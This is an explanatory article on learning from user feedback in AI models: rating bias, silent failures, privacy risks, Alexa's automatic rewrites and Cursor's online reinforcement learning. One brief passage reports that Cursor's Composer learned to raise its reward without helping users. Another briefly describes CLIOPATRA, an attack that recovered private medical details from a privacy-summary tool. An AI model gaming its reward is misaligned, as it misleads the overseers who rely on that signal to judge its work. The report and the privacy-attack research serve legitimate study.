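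Sparse ratings are a problem mainly when the people who give them aren't typical. In a hypothetical case, an assistant handles 1,000 conversations, 800 of them well. Users rate 10% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, giving 80 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down. The approval rate is 50%, although 80% of the conversations went well. If the vendor then asked every user for a rating and all of them responded, approval would rise to 80% without any change in the assistant. A sudden rise in thumbs-down after a release is still a good reason to look at the logs, as long as the rating button and the mix of users haven't changed.

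Users also can't mark down an error they don't notice. Adobe ranks answers that look right but are wrong as the most severe faults, and these are the most likely to get a thumbs-up or no rating. A thumbs-down applies to the final answer, so an engineer can't tell from it which component failed.

A user who gives no feedback may be satisfied, may have given up or may have missed a mistake. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, the largest attempt to measure silent failures, covers 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.6 classed 63% of the conversations as failures. In 79% of these the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and the rest were mixed.

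The 79% figure calls for caution because a model assigned the labels and 63% of the conversations contain only one user message, so those users had no later message in which to object. In longer conversations, users showed no overt reaction to 50% of failures. When the researchers had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to below 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again "invisible", but no user saw these answers, so this test can't show whether people would have complained.

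In *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction*, ByteDance researchers Zhao and Jiang (2026) tried to predict from a sales assistant's answer whether the user's next reaction would show that the problem was resolved. They excluded silent endings whose meaning was unclear, and they warn that some of these may hide dissatisfaction. Their system also learned that a bare "OK" may mean only that the user has received the message. It predicted more than 75% of reactions correctly, where guessing would get about half, but only on data that was cleaner than ordinary logs and had equal numbers of resolved and unresolved cases.

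### Feedback in the conversation itself

Many users who never use a rating button still write "that's wrong", rephrase their request or say thank you. Researchers call this naturally occurring feedback. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) manually reviewed 223 multi-turn conversations and found 101 cases in 77 of them. The most common were rephrased requests (37) and requests for clarification (24). Only nine were praise, perhaps because thanking the assistant, unlike correcting it, can't get the user a better answer.

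Counts from WildChat vary widely, even though the conversations come from the same collection:

- Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 12.8% of 148,715 multi-turn conversations.
- Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, sampled 10,000 follow-up messages and classed 17% as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neutral.
- Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, classed 26.5% of all user messages as new attempts with feedback, which is over a third of the follow-ups.

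All three teams labelled with language models, and they counted different things. Jin and colleagues included users who merely refined a request, and Shi and colleagues counted conversations rather than messages. Liu and colleagues, who labelled by hand, found feedback in more than half of the messages late in a conversation. Complaints are therefore easier to find in long conversations, but those conversations don't reliably show how often users in general are dissatisfied.

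Much of this feedback doesn't point to a fault. A user may ask for a pasta recipe and then add that it should be vegan, which is useful to know but not really an error in the first answer. In their 2026 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as ones that would apply to other people asking the same question. A human annotator agreed with 86% of the classifications checked.

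Some feedback rewards the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that the requests behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average, and that some users praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused. Peng and colleagues found that users also complained about correct refusals. A small amount of bad feedback can matter a great deal if it is concentrated in one sensitive area. Peng and colleagues fixed only about 572 of these mistaken complaints in a dataset of 186,000, but a scoring model trained without that correction scored 28.5% on a test of justified refusals, compared with 90.4% with it.

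Researchers also disagree about how much the content of a complaint helps. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model answer again, either from scratch or with the user's complaint included, and compared the results with an automatic scorer. On one set of conversations, the scorer rated the version informed by the complaint higher only 19% of the time. When the scorer was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such scorers underrate feedback because they fail to detect the improvement. In their tests with planted errors, a complaint that explained the fix raised the share of errors corrected from 86.3% to 95.6% for a stronger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a weaker one. Telling the model only that something was wrong, which is about all a thumbs-down conveys, added 3 to 10 percentage points.

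On real complaints, the gains were 19 points for the stronger model and 27 for the weaker one, but these figures come from the judge that agreed poorly with people on real conversations. The results on planted errors are better evidence, although a model wrote those complaints and real users are seldom as clear. Those results give a review team good reason to read a conversation in which a user objected, even if the model judge found nothing wrong.

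## Which approach protects users' privacy better?

Vendors on both sides of the automation question say their method protects privacy, but they are trying to prevent different harms. Moveworks wants to keep one user's confidential text out of the answers other users get. Amazon's Alexa researchers want fewer employees and contractors to read or hear what users say.

### Leaks to other users, or readers at the vendor

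Moveworks wants people to check data before a model is trained on it, to keep private text out of the model's weights. This means that Moveworks staff read masked logs.

In *A Self-Learning Framework for Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, Liu, Guo and colleagues on the Alexa team treat human review as part of the privacy problem. Privacy rules may let annotators hear recordings only from users who have consented, and may limit what else they learn about a user. The vendor then has less data, from people who may not be typical, and the resulting models may serve everyone else badly. The team's alternative is a model that infers from a conversation whether the user was dissatisfied, so no one has to label each request by hand.

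This approach reduces human review but doesn't eliminate it. Amazon trained the interpreting model partly on manual annotations, although the team says it seldom needed retraining because the way users reacted changed little. Staff also approve some of the rewrites the system proposes for less common requests. Liu and colleagues claim only that their method mitigates the privacy concern, and they don't measure how much less people read or hear.

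In 2019, news reports revealed how much human reviewers listened to recordings from voice assistants. Bloomberg reported in April that Amazon had thousands of workers around the world transcribing and labelling Alexa recordings. In July, a contractor gave more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, which found that devices had made some of them by accident. The Guardian reported the same month that Apple's contractors heard medical details and couples having sex in Siri recordings. Apple suspended the work and later resumed it only with users' consent, Google paused it in the European Union, and Amazon let users opt out. Recordings are especially hard to anonymize because the voice itself can identify the speaker.

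### Why removing names isn't enough

Masking, pseudonymisation and anonymisation protect privacy to different degrees. Pseudonymisation replaces a person's identifiers with a code such as "user 4817", but someone keeps the information needed to link the code to the person. Pseudonymised data still counts as personal data under the GDPR. Data is anonymous, and outside the GDPR, only if nobody can identify the person by any means they are reasonably likely to use.

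Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) takes three tests for anonymity from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board. The tests require that no combination of details is unique to one person, that nobody can match the data to information held elsewhere about the same person, and that the data cannot support a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual.

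Conversations easily fail these tests. Suppose an employee tells a workplace assistant, "I'm the only wheelchair user in the Leeds office, and my manager keeps commenting on my pregnancy." Masking may remove "Leeds", but a colleague who reads the rest will know who wrote it. An annotator in another country probably won't, so the risk depends partly on who reads the log.

Masking also misses some identifying details. Moveworks describes its usage data as masked and anonymised but gives no error rate for either step. If software caught 99% of identifying details and every conversation contained five, about 5% of conversations would still contain at least one, assuming the misses were independent. Someone who read 300 conversations would see about 15 of these.

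People also bring assistants problems they wouldn't want a stranger to connect with them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) summarises a Stanford study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. In over half, users delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. They did so most often when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. Claude sorted the conversations, and the study measured what was at stake rather than how many personal details users gave. Still, it is hard to get useful advice about a debt or a divorce without describing one's circumstances.

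### Reading groups instead of conversations

A vendor can also have a model read the conversations and show its staff only summaries of groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool of this kind at Anthropic, which has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. It works in six steps:

1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
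2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups the conversations whose numbers are close together.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the answers from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
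6. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to something narrower.

Analysts who use the tool for research see only the groups, not the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running it on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. A person reading the same conversations for three minutes each would need 5,000 hours.

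In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the group summaries. They count facts about a 15-person business as private, as well as facts about individuals. They offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Their system uses several imperfect layers of protection so that each layer can catch what others miss, which works less well if the layers tend to fail on the same conversations.

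Outside tests have since had mixed results. In 2026, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit to try to identify users from summaries it planned to publish. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project, and the company now plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that recovered the medical histories in synthetic conversations in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic considers an attack of this general kind on the live system possible but far too difficult for what it would yield. The Imperial audit is good evidence about what people can learn from the published summaries alone, but weaker evidence about attackers who can do more than read them.

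### What group summaries hide from a repair team

The details that could identify a user are often the same ones that explain a fault. In the invented electronics shop, a tool like Clio could show that many customers asked about returns. It wouldn't show that 17 of the 21 wrong answers came from one old article, because the analyst couldn't open the logs and see what the search had returned. The one wrong cancellation wouldn't appear in the results, because the tool discards small groups. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio isn't useful for finding rare events, even serious ones.

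Analysts also have trouble telling whether a group's title is accurate. Anthropic warns that a model required to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however trivial, unless it can answer "nothing notable". Titles can also exaggerate, for example by describing mere agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". When three outside research groups used the tool in 2026, the company withheld all of Oxford University's results for one question because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading descriptions.

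In a published test, Clio put 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations in the right category, but that test covered topics. The original paper didn't validate Clio on questions about how the assistant behaved, which are the ones a repair team would ask. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups, so a team that compared group sizes before and after a release could see an improvement that hadn't happened. For this reason, Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is.

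Group summaries are more useful for deciding which logs people should read. Tamkin and colleagues describe how Anthropic uses Clio this way to look for abuse. For those runs, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final check. A few authorised staff can link the results to accounts, and designated reviewers may read conversations flagged for breaking the company's rules. Anthropic can therefore change Clio's privacy protections when it has a reason to look closer.

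### What a model remembers

Moveworks' fear about training is based on memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce passages from its training data. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to reproduce hundreds of passages word for word, including names, phone numbers and email addresses, even though each passage appeared in only one training document. GPT-2 had learned from public web pages, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model trained on users' ratings would leak its training data.

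In Moveworks' example, a user approves the second summary of a company document, and training then makes that summary's wording more likely. Some of the wording reflects a good way to summarise, but some may state a fact, such as the date a department will close, and training cannot reliably separate the two. A search tool can check whether an employee is allowed to open the document before it returns a passage, but the model's weights contain no such permissions, so a colleague without access might get the date by asking about the department.

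A model might retain nothing usable from a single example, but the privacy risk grows with repetition, for instance if dozens of employees approve answers that mention the same closure.

Moveworks recommends human review of training data as the safeguard, but its own example suggests that review would catch only some of the problems. A reviewer can spot a phone number that masking missed. In the example, though, the user didn't realise that the summary contained something private to the team, and an annotator at the vendor knows even less about who may see what. Fine-tuning on human-approved examples can therefore leak private information too. A vendor avoids this risk by keeping conversation text out of the model's weights and using the logs only to correct articles, prompts and tools, as the GOV.UK Chat team does.

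### Getting data back out

Researchers have looked for ways to remove private data from a model with less computation than retraining it from an earlier checkpoint requires. A 2019 proposal by Bourtoule and colleagues, which Moveworks cites, splits the training data among several models so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them, though each model is trained on less data. Other methods adjust the finished weights until the model stops producing the unwanted information. It is hard to prove that this has worked, because a model that never outputs a fact during testing may still output it in response to an untested question.

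Frequent updates make it harder to remove a user's data from the model. At Cursor's fastest pace of one checkpoint every five hours, the company could have produced 144 checkpoints by the time a user asked for deletion 30 days after a conversation. Returning to the checkpoint from before the conversation would discard a month of training. Repeating that month without the user's data would require the company to have kept everyone else's, which conflicts with deleting logs quickly.

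Under their current terms, vendors don't promise to remove users' data from models. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, as of 10 July 2026, deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but the data stays in models already trained and in training runs already under way. This applies to planned releases, so the problem isn't unique to automatic loops.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allow themselves

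The big consumer assistants combine human review with training, so their users face both kinds of risk. The table covers personal accounts. Except where it gives another date, it is based on OpenAI's help page as of 2 December 2026, Anthropic's as of 10 July 2026 and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* as of 26 October 2026.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human reading** | Authorised staff and contractors, for abuse, support, legal matters and, unless the user opts out, model improvement | Authorised staff may read conversations flagged for breaking the rules (2024) | Trained reviewers, including contractors, read a subset |
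| **Training** | Yes, unless the user opts out | Only if the user allows it or submits feedback | Yes, unless the user turns off "Keep activity" |
| **Deletion and retention** | Deletes chats within 30 days of a request, unless it has already separated them from the account or needs them for security or legal reasons | Deletes chats within 30 days of a request; may keep de-identified data for up to five years if the user allows training | Deletes activity after 18 months by default; keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them |
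| **After a rating** | May train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out (March 2026) | Stores the whole conversation for up to five years | Even with "Keep activity" off, collects the last 24 hours of chats and keeps what people review for up to three years |

A company may keep a conversation much longer if the user rates it. Google normally keeps a chat for 72 hours if the user has turned off "Keep activity", but it may keep the chat for three years if the user submits feedback. It may also collect files and content from connected apps that appeared in those chats. Anthropic leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied it into the conversation.

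Separating a chat from an account only partly protects the user. Google does this before it sends chats to outside contractors, and Anthropic removes user and customer IDs from feedback before using it, but the text itself can still reveal who wrote it. Separation can also make deletion harder, because the vendor may no longer be able to tell which chats belong to the person asking. OpenAI explicitly exempts from deletion chats that it has de-identified and separated from an account.

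Refusing to let a vendor train on chats doesn't stop people from reading them either. When "Keep activity" is off, Google may still show chats to reviewers to protect its users and the public. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that since 9 June 2026 the company has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for businesses whose arrangements otherwise provide for no retention. It does this to detect misuse that becomes visible only across many requests. By default no employee can read this material, but approved reviewers may do so if automatic systems flag it, and a log that they can't alter records each access.

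Privacy terms can also change after a customer signs up. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that consumers would have to choose whether it could train on their chats, and that it would keep the chats of those who agreed for five years instead of 30 days.

### Who sees the data, where it stays and what can be deleted

| Method | Who may see private text | Where the data stays | Whether the vendor can delete it |
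|---|---|---|---|
| People review logs and fix articles, prompts or tools | Reviewers | Logs, notes and test questions | Yes, if it can find every copy |
| People review logs and fine-tune the model | Reviewers, and other users if the model repeats the text | Logs, training examples and weights | From files, yes; from weights, reliably only by retraining |
| Analysts read group summaries | Analysts, if a summary leaks | Logs and summaries | Yes, except for summaries it has published |
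| A loop updates a table of rewrites | People who label examples or approve rewrites, and other users if a shared rewrite contains private text | Logs, the table and the model that interprets feedback | From the logs and table, yes |
| A loop retrains the model | Other users if the model repeats the text, and any staff who investigate problems | Logs and every later checkpoint | From logs, yes; from weights, reliably only by retraining |

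For a workplace assistant that handles confidential documents, log review without fine-tuning protects users best. A few trained readers see masked text, under rules that the customer can inspect. The vendor can delete what they used, but it has to keep track of the copies. The electronics shop turned 21 customers' failed questions into regression tests, which would remain after the original logs were deleted unless someone had recorded where the tests came from.

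The balance is different for a voice assistant in a bedroom, where the main fear is that a stranger will listen. Alexa's table of rewrites has an advantage there, because fewer people need to listen and the vendor can remove a bad entry without retraining a language model. The vendor should share a rewrite only if many users' behaviour supports it, for the same reason that Clio discards small groups. Moveworks' privacy argument has little force against this kind of loop, but it is strong against loops that retrain the model and nearly as strong against fine-tuning that a person has approved.

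## How do automatic feedback loops work, and what have they gained?

The Alexa researchers argued for automation partly on privacy grounds. They also argued that human annotators were too slow and expensive for a service of Alexa's size and often couldn't tell what a user had wanted.

### Why Amazon wanted less annotation

Alexa was then a chain of components. One turned speech into text, another identified the type of request, and another matched names to particular songs or places. Each had learned from examples that people had labelled. Liu and colleagues write that each subject area, such as music or shopping, usually requires tens of thousands of labelled requests. Labelling that many can take dozens to hundreds of annotators, and a company may need separate teams for each component and language.

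Annotators can lack the context to interpret a request, and hiring more of them doesn't supply it. Someone who asks about the weather in Olympia may mean a city in the United States or a place in Greece, and an annotator can't tell which without knowing where the user is. "Fearless" is more likely to be a film if the request comes from a television remote. If it comes from a speaker, it could be any of several songs, and an annotator who doesn't know the user's tastes has to guess from overall popularity. Privacy rules may prevent annotators from seeing this information. The user knows the answer, and often reveals it by stopping the song and asking again.

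Manual repair also takes time. When a new song called "Home" becomes a hit overnight, the assistant keeps playing older songs of that name until someone fixes the problem. Testing each component separately can also be misleading. Given "play dancing on my own tiesto remix", an improved language component would separate the song from the artist. If the music service needs the whole phrase as the title, the request fails even though the component's score has gone up. Users' reactions reflect the combined result of all the components.

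These arguments suit a service that handles millions of requests a day, many nearly identical, from users who object within seconds. They apply less well to a workplace assistant that gets a few thousand varied questions a week. Its reviewers can usually see the search results and tool calls in the log, so they have more context than Alexa's annotators had. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their loop improves faster with more use, and that a company still needs labelled data to build an initial product that people will use.

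### From a rephrased request to a rewrite

The published accounts describe an older Alexa. Ponnusamy and colleagues wrote about the first version of its rewriting system. Liu and colleagues wrote about a later version and mentioned large language models only as a future direction.

The later system relied on Amazon's "feedback interpreter", the model that inferred users' dissatisfaction. A response that left the user dissatisfied was a "defect". To judge a response, the interpreter used up to two exchanges before it and two after it, along with the time between exchanges. If a user said "stop" and then asked for "Fearless by Taylor Swift", the previous song was probably the wrong one. About 93% of the feedback on defective responses was implicit, so a system that relied on explicit feedback would have missed most of it.

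Amazon used an absorbing Markov chain to find out what users had meant. A Markov chain describes a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and an absorbing state is one the process can't leave. Here the ordinary states were requests, and the two absorbing states were success and failure. Amazon calculated the probabilities from three months of anonymised logs covering millions of customers. It treated a series of requests as one attempt if each came within 45 seconds of the one before.

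Suppose that 20% of users who say "play rumer" get the song they want. Another 60% rephrase the request as "play rumor by lee brice", which succeeds 90% of the time, and the remaining 20% give up. (The requests come from Amazon's examples, but the percentages are invented.) The two wordings then have these scores:

- Original: 20%
- Rewrite: 60% × 90% = 54%

The rewrite has the higher score, so the system would replace "play rumer" with it from then on.

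In general, a wording's score is the probability that a user who starts with the original request ends up satisfied after using that wording last. For a starting request s and a candidate t, the formula is:

score(t) = P(success | t) × (I + Q + Q² + Q³ + …)ₛₜ

Q is a table of the probabilities of moving from each request to every other, and I stands for taking no steps. Q² covers routes of two steps and Q³ routes of three. The sum I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … equals (I − Q)⁻¹, so in principle a computer can calculate it without following every route.

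The sum also accounts for users who repeat themselves. Ponnusamy and colleagues give the example of a user whose request for the album "Despicable Me" comes out as "stickable me". The user then has four equally likely options: repeat the request, give up, or try either of two other wordings, both of which lead to a successful request. Half of users therefore take a successful route straight away, another eighth do so after one repetition, and so on, for a total of 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …, or two-thirds.

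Alexa's chain had about a million states, even after Amazon grouped wordings that its language component interpreted the same way. Calculating (I − Q)⁻¹ for all of them was impractical, so the system followed routes of up to five steps from each starting point. About 97% of starting points had routes that short.

The method has two weaknesses. It counted an attempt as successful if it found no sign of failure, so a user who silently put up with the wrong song counted as satisfied. The comparison of scores also doesn't account for what happens to users whose original request already worked. In the example, the 20% who got what they wanted from "play rumer" might now get something else.

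Some rewrites changed what the user had asked for. The system turned "play carter five by lil wayne" into a request for "carter four", possibly because the logs included a period when the first request usually failed and people settled for the other album. It also replaced a request for a named playlist with "shuffle my songs". After the original request failed, users had tried many different alternatives, which had a generic request in common.

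### Testing rewrites on live requests

Even a good rewrite can go out of date. If another artist has a hit called "Fearless", a rule that adds "by Taylor Swift" to the request will start returning the wrong song, and updating the rewriting models could take hours or days. The later system therefore kept testing its choices with Thompson sampling, a method for choosing among options whose success rates are uncertain. It could leave the request alone, use one of the proposed rewrites, or ask the user a question such as "Did you mean…?"

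For each option, the method keeps a Beta distribution that describes how plausible each possible success rate is, given the option's record. A new option starts at Beta(1, 1), where every rate is equally plausible. Each success adds 1 to the first number and each failure adds 1 to the second. The average of Beta(a, b) is a / (a + b). For every request, the system draws a random success rate from each option's distribution and uses the option with the highest draw.

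In an invented case, a request has succeeded 3 times out of 10 in its original form and 8 times out of 10 when rewritten. The original is at Beta(4, 8), with an average of 33%, and the rewrite is at Beta(9, 3), with an average of 75%. Then the new hit comes out and the rewrite fails every time the system uses it. If the original's record stays the same, the figures change as follows:

| Failures in a row | Rewrite's distribution | Rewrite's average | Chance that the system picks the original |
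|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(9, 3) | 75% | 1.5% |
| 8 | Beta(9, 11) | 45% | 25% |
| 16 | Beta(9, 19) | 32% | 52% |

After 15 failures the two averages are equal, and after the sixteenth the rewrite's average is lower. But the system tries the original more and more often from the first failure on, so some users get it instead of the bad rewrite long before then.

Sixteen failures might take only minutes to accumulate for a popular request, but months for a rare one. A long record of success also slows the change, because the published algorithm gives old results the same weight as new ones. If both options had ten times as much history, at Beta(40, 80) and Beta(90, 30), the rewrite's average would fall below the original's only after 151 failures in a row.

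### What the rewrites gained

In an A/B test lasting more than two weeks, Ponnusamy and colleagues found that the first version cut defects, as scored by a model, by over 30% on rewritten requests. Three months after the release, the team compared each rewrite with leaving the request alone and found 11.8 rewrites that were significantly better for every one that was significantly worse. This ratio counts each rewrite once, however many people it affected. Before the release, the team had estimated a ratio of 12.0 from 5,679 rewrites that people had labelled.

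The later system combined several methods. One searched for similar requests that had worked before, including the user's own, so "play imagine" could lead to John Lennon's song for one person and Ariana Grande's for another. Another could produce wordings that no user had tried. To measure the effect, Amazon left unchanged 2% of the requests that the system would have rewritten. Over six weeks, the rewritten requests had about 18% fewer defects than the unchanged ones.

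Rewrites affected only about 5.3% of Alexa's traffic. If those requests went wrong as often as any others, the system prevented about 1% of all defects. The real figure was probably higher, because the system was designed to pick out requests that were likely to fail. If they went wrong three times as often as average, it prevented about 3%. The weekly reduction in defects among rewritten requests rose only from 17.66% to 18.23% over the six weeks, so these figures give little evidence that the gains compounded.

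Another problem is that the feedback interpreter both guided the loop and measured its success. Amazon checked the interpreter by having people label 20,000 exchanges it had not learned from. Their labels showed a 17.1% reduction in defects, somewhat less than the interpreter's estimate of 19.8% for the same sample.

People still did a good deal of work in this system, which its designers describe as needing no annotators in the loop. They labelled the interpreter's training data, approved some rewrites, and labelled a sample of traffic every week while the first version was in production. Automation still saved Amazon a lot of labelling, because it didn't need separate labelled examples for each fix. But the tests compared rewritten requests with unchanged ones, so they can't show whether reviewers with the same budget would have found better fixes.

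### Retraining a model on users' reactions

Cursor's feedback loops change the model's weights. Cursor first used one for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a very large record of which suggestions people accept.

A suggestion that nobody wants is a distraction, so Tab also has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate this with a simple reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

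0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gets an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance gets -0.15. A model trained to raise this reward should learn to make no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on factors such as the size of the suggestion.

Cursor used a policy gradient method, which makes the model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward and less likely to repeat those that earned a low one. It could instead have left the model unchanged and added a filter. According to an outside analysis from 2022, GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, used a small separate model to score each situation and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. The policy gradient method needs reactions to the current model's suggestions, because earlier rejections are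 a poorer guide to the model's mistakes once an update has changed what it suggests. Cursor therefore deploys each new checkpoint quickly, and takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release one and collect the data for the next step.

Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the loop mainly made Tab less distracting. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and they would still accept about 30, so rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to about 49.

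Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has a more difficult job. It reads files, runs commands and makes edits over many steps. Cursor can train it in simulated coding environments, but as Jackson and colleagues point out, it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. For the live loop, the company repeats these stages:

1. It serves the current checkpoint to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them.
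2. Software in the editor records how they respond. Most tasks are short, so feedback usually arrives within an hour of a suggested edit.
3. A data pipeline turns the responses into rewards. Part of the reward depends on the edits that Composer makes, and invalid tool calls count against it.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
5. Automated tests, including Cursor's own CursorBench, check the new checkpoint for significant regressions.
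6. If the results are good, the company deploys the checkpoint and begins collecting reactions to it.

The tests in the fifth stage serve the same purpose as a release decision in log review. They can stop a checkpoint only if it has become worse at something they measure. Composer learned some ways to raise its reward without helping users, and Cursor had to change the reward to stop this.

Cursor gives three results from A/B testing for Composer 1.5:

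| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that remain in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (the delay before a response) | −10.3% |

All the changes are in the right direction, but the first two are small. If they are relative changes and users had sent dissatisfied messages after 200 of every 1,000 answers, they would now send them after about 194. Such a gain could still be worthwhile if Cursor can repeat it several times a week. But the company doesn't give the number of users, the length of the test or the margin of error, and nobody outside it has checked the figures. Edits can also remain in the code because the programmer missed a mistake in them.

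Cursor published this account on 26 March 2026, and it is unclear whether the company still retrains on live reactions every few hours. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor's announcement from 18 May, doesn't mention the practice and concentrates on other training methods. Cursor trained the new model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the program's tests pass. Cursor was also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models.

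### Learning from follow-up messages

A single reward for a long task gives the model little information about which step went wrong. Cursor tackled this in Composer 2.5 by adding a short written hint where the model made a mistake. For example, if the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, the hint listed the available tools. Cursor then trained the model to behave without the hint as it would with it.

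*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's next message as the hint. The method is a form of self-distillation. Distillation usually trains a model to imitate a stronger one, but here the model learns to imitate the answer it would have given if it had already seen the user's reaction.

The training works on tokens. After the user has replied, the model goes back over its original answer and calculates the probability of each token twice, once with the user's reply in its input and once without. The difference is the token's score:

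Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

Here π is the probability the model assigns, yᵢ is the token, and y₁…yᵢ₋₁ are the tokens before it in the answer. The conversation before the answer is x, and the user's next message is o. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "YES" or "NO". The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that it should have given one word. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 80% to 90% and lowers that of the comma after it from 60% to 10%. "YES" then scores about +0.12 and the comma about −1.8. Training therefore strongly discourages the model from continuing after the first word and barely changes the correct part of the answer.

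The method needs no ratings, separate reward model or second answer. Messages without feedback also tend to have little effect. When a user asked for an email and then asked about 27 × 4, the scores for the email were close to zero. But a score measures only how far the user's message shifts the model's probabilities, and the user may be mistaken.

Unlike Alexa's and Cursor's figures, the main results of Kleine Buening and colleagues come from a fixed dataset. They trained on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations that contain signs of feedback. These conversations contained about 50,000 answers followed by another message from the user. The users were reacting to answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not from the models being trained. As a further check, the team trained one model on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations.

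| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answer quality) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

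The larger model improved on every test when it learned from the selected conversations. The smaller one improved a lot on general answer quality but became worse at maths and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues call that decline mild, although a drop of 1.2 points from 9.0 is 13%. When the larger model learned from random conversations instead, it also became worse at maths and coding. Two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, gained less than two points on each test. The researchers suggest that the method works best when the model is already good at using a correction, which would explain why the smaller model did worse.

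The users' reactions seem to matter. When the team trained the smaller model only to imitate the answers in the same conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Most of those answers came from older models, and many had disappointed users, so imitating them was unlikely to help.

The paper also tests learning during use, but only with simulated users. In one test, Qwen3-4B adapted to a user who liked short, casual answers. A judge preferred its answers to the original model's over 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and over 95% after 200. When the user's preference was reversed, the model soon adapted to the new one. Another language model both simulated the user and judged the answers, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly the method would learn from real people, who are less consistent.

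Jin and colleagues at Meta turned complaints into training data in a different way. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite an answer in response to the user's objection, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. They call the general approach reinforcement learning from human interaction, or RLHI. In a second version, a model summarises the user's preferences from earlier conversations, Llama writes 64 answers to a request, and a scoring model uses the summary to pick the best and worst answers for training.

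Both versions improved the model. In a test where OpenAI's o3 judged Llama's answers against ChatGPT's original ones, Llama's win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0% with rewrites and 51.3% with the user summaries. Ten people who each judged 50 cases preferred the trained models to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons.

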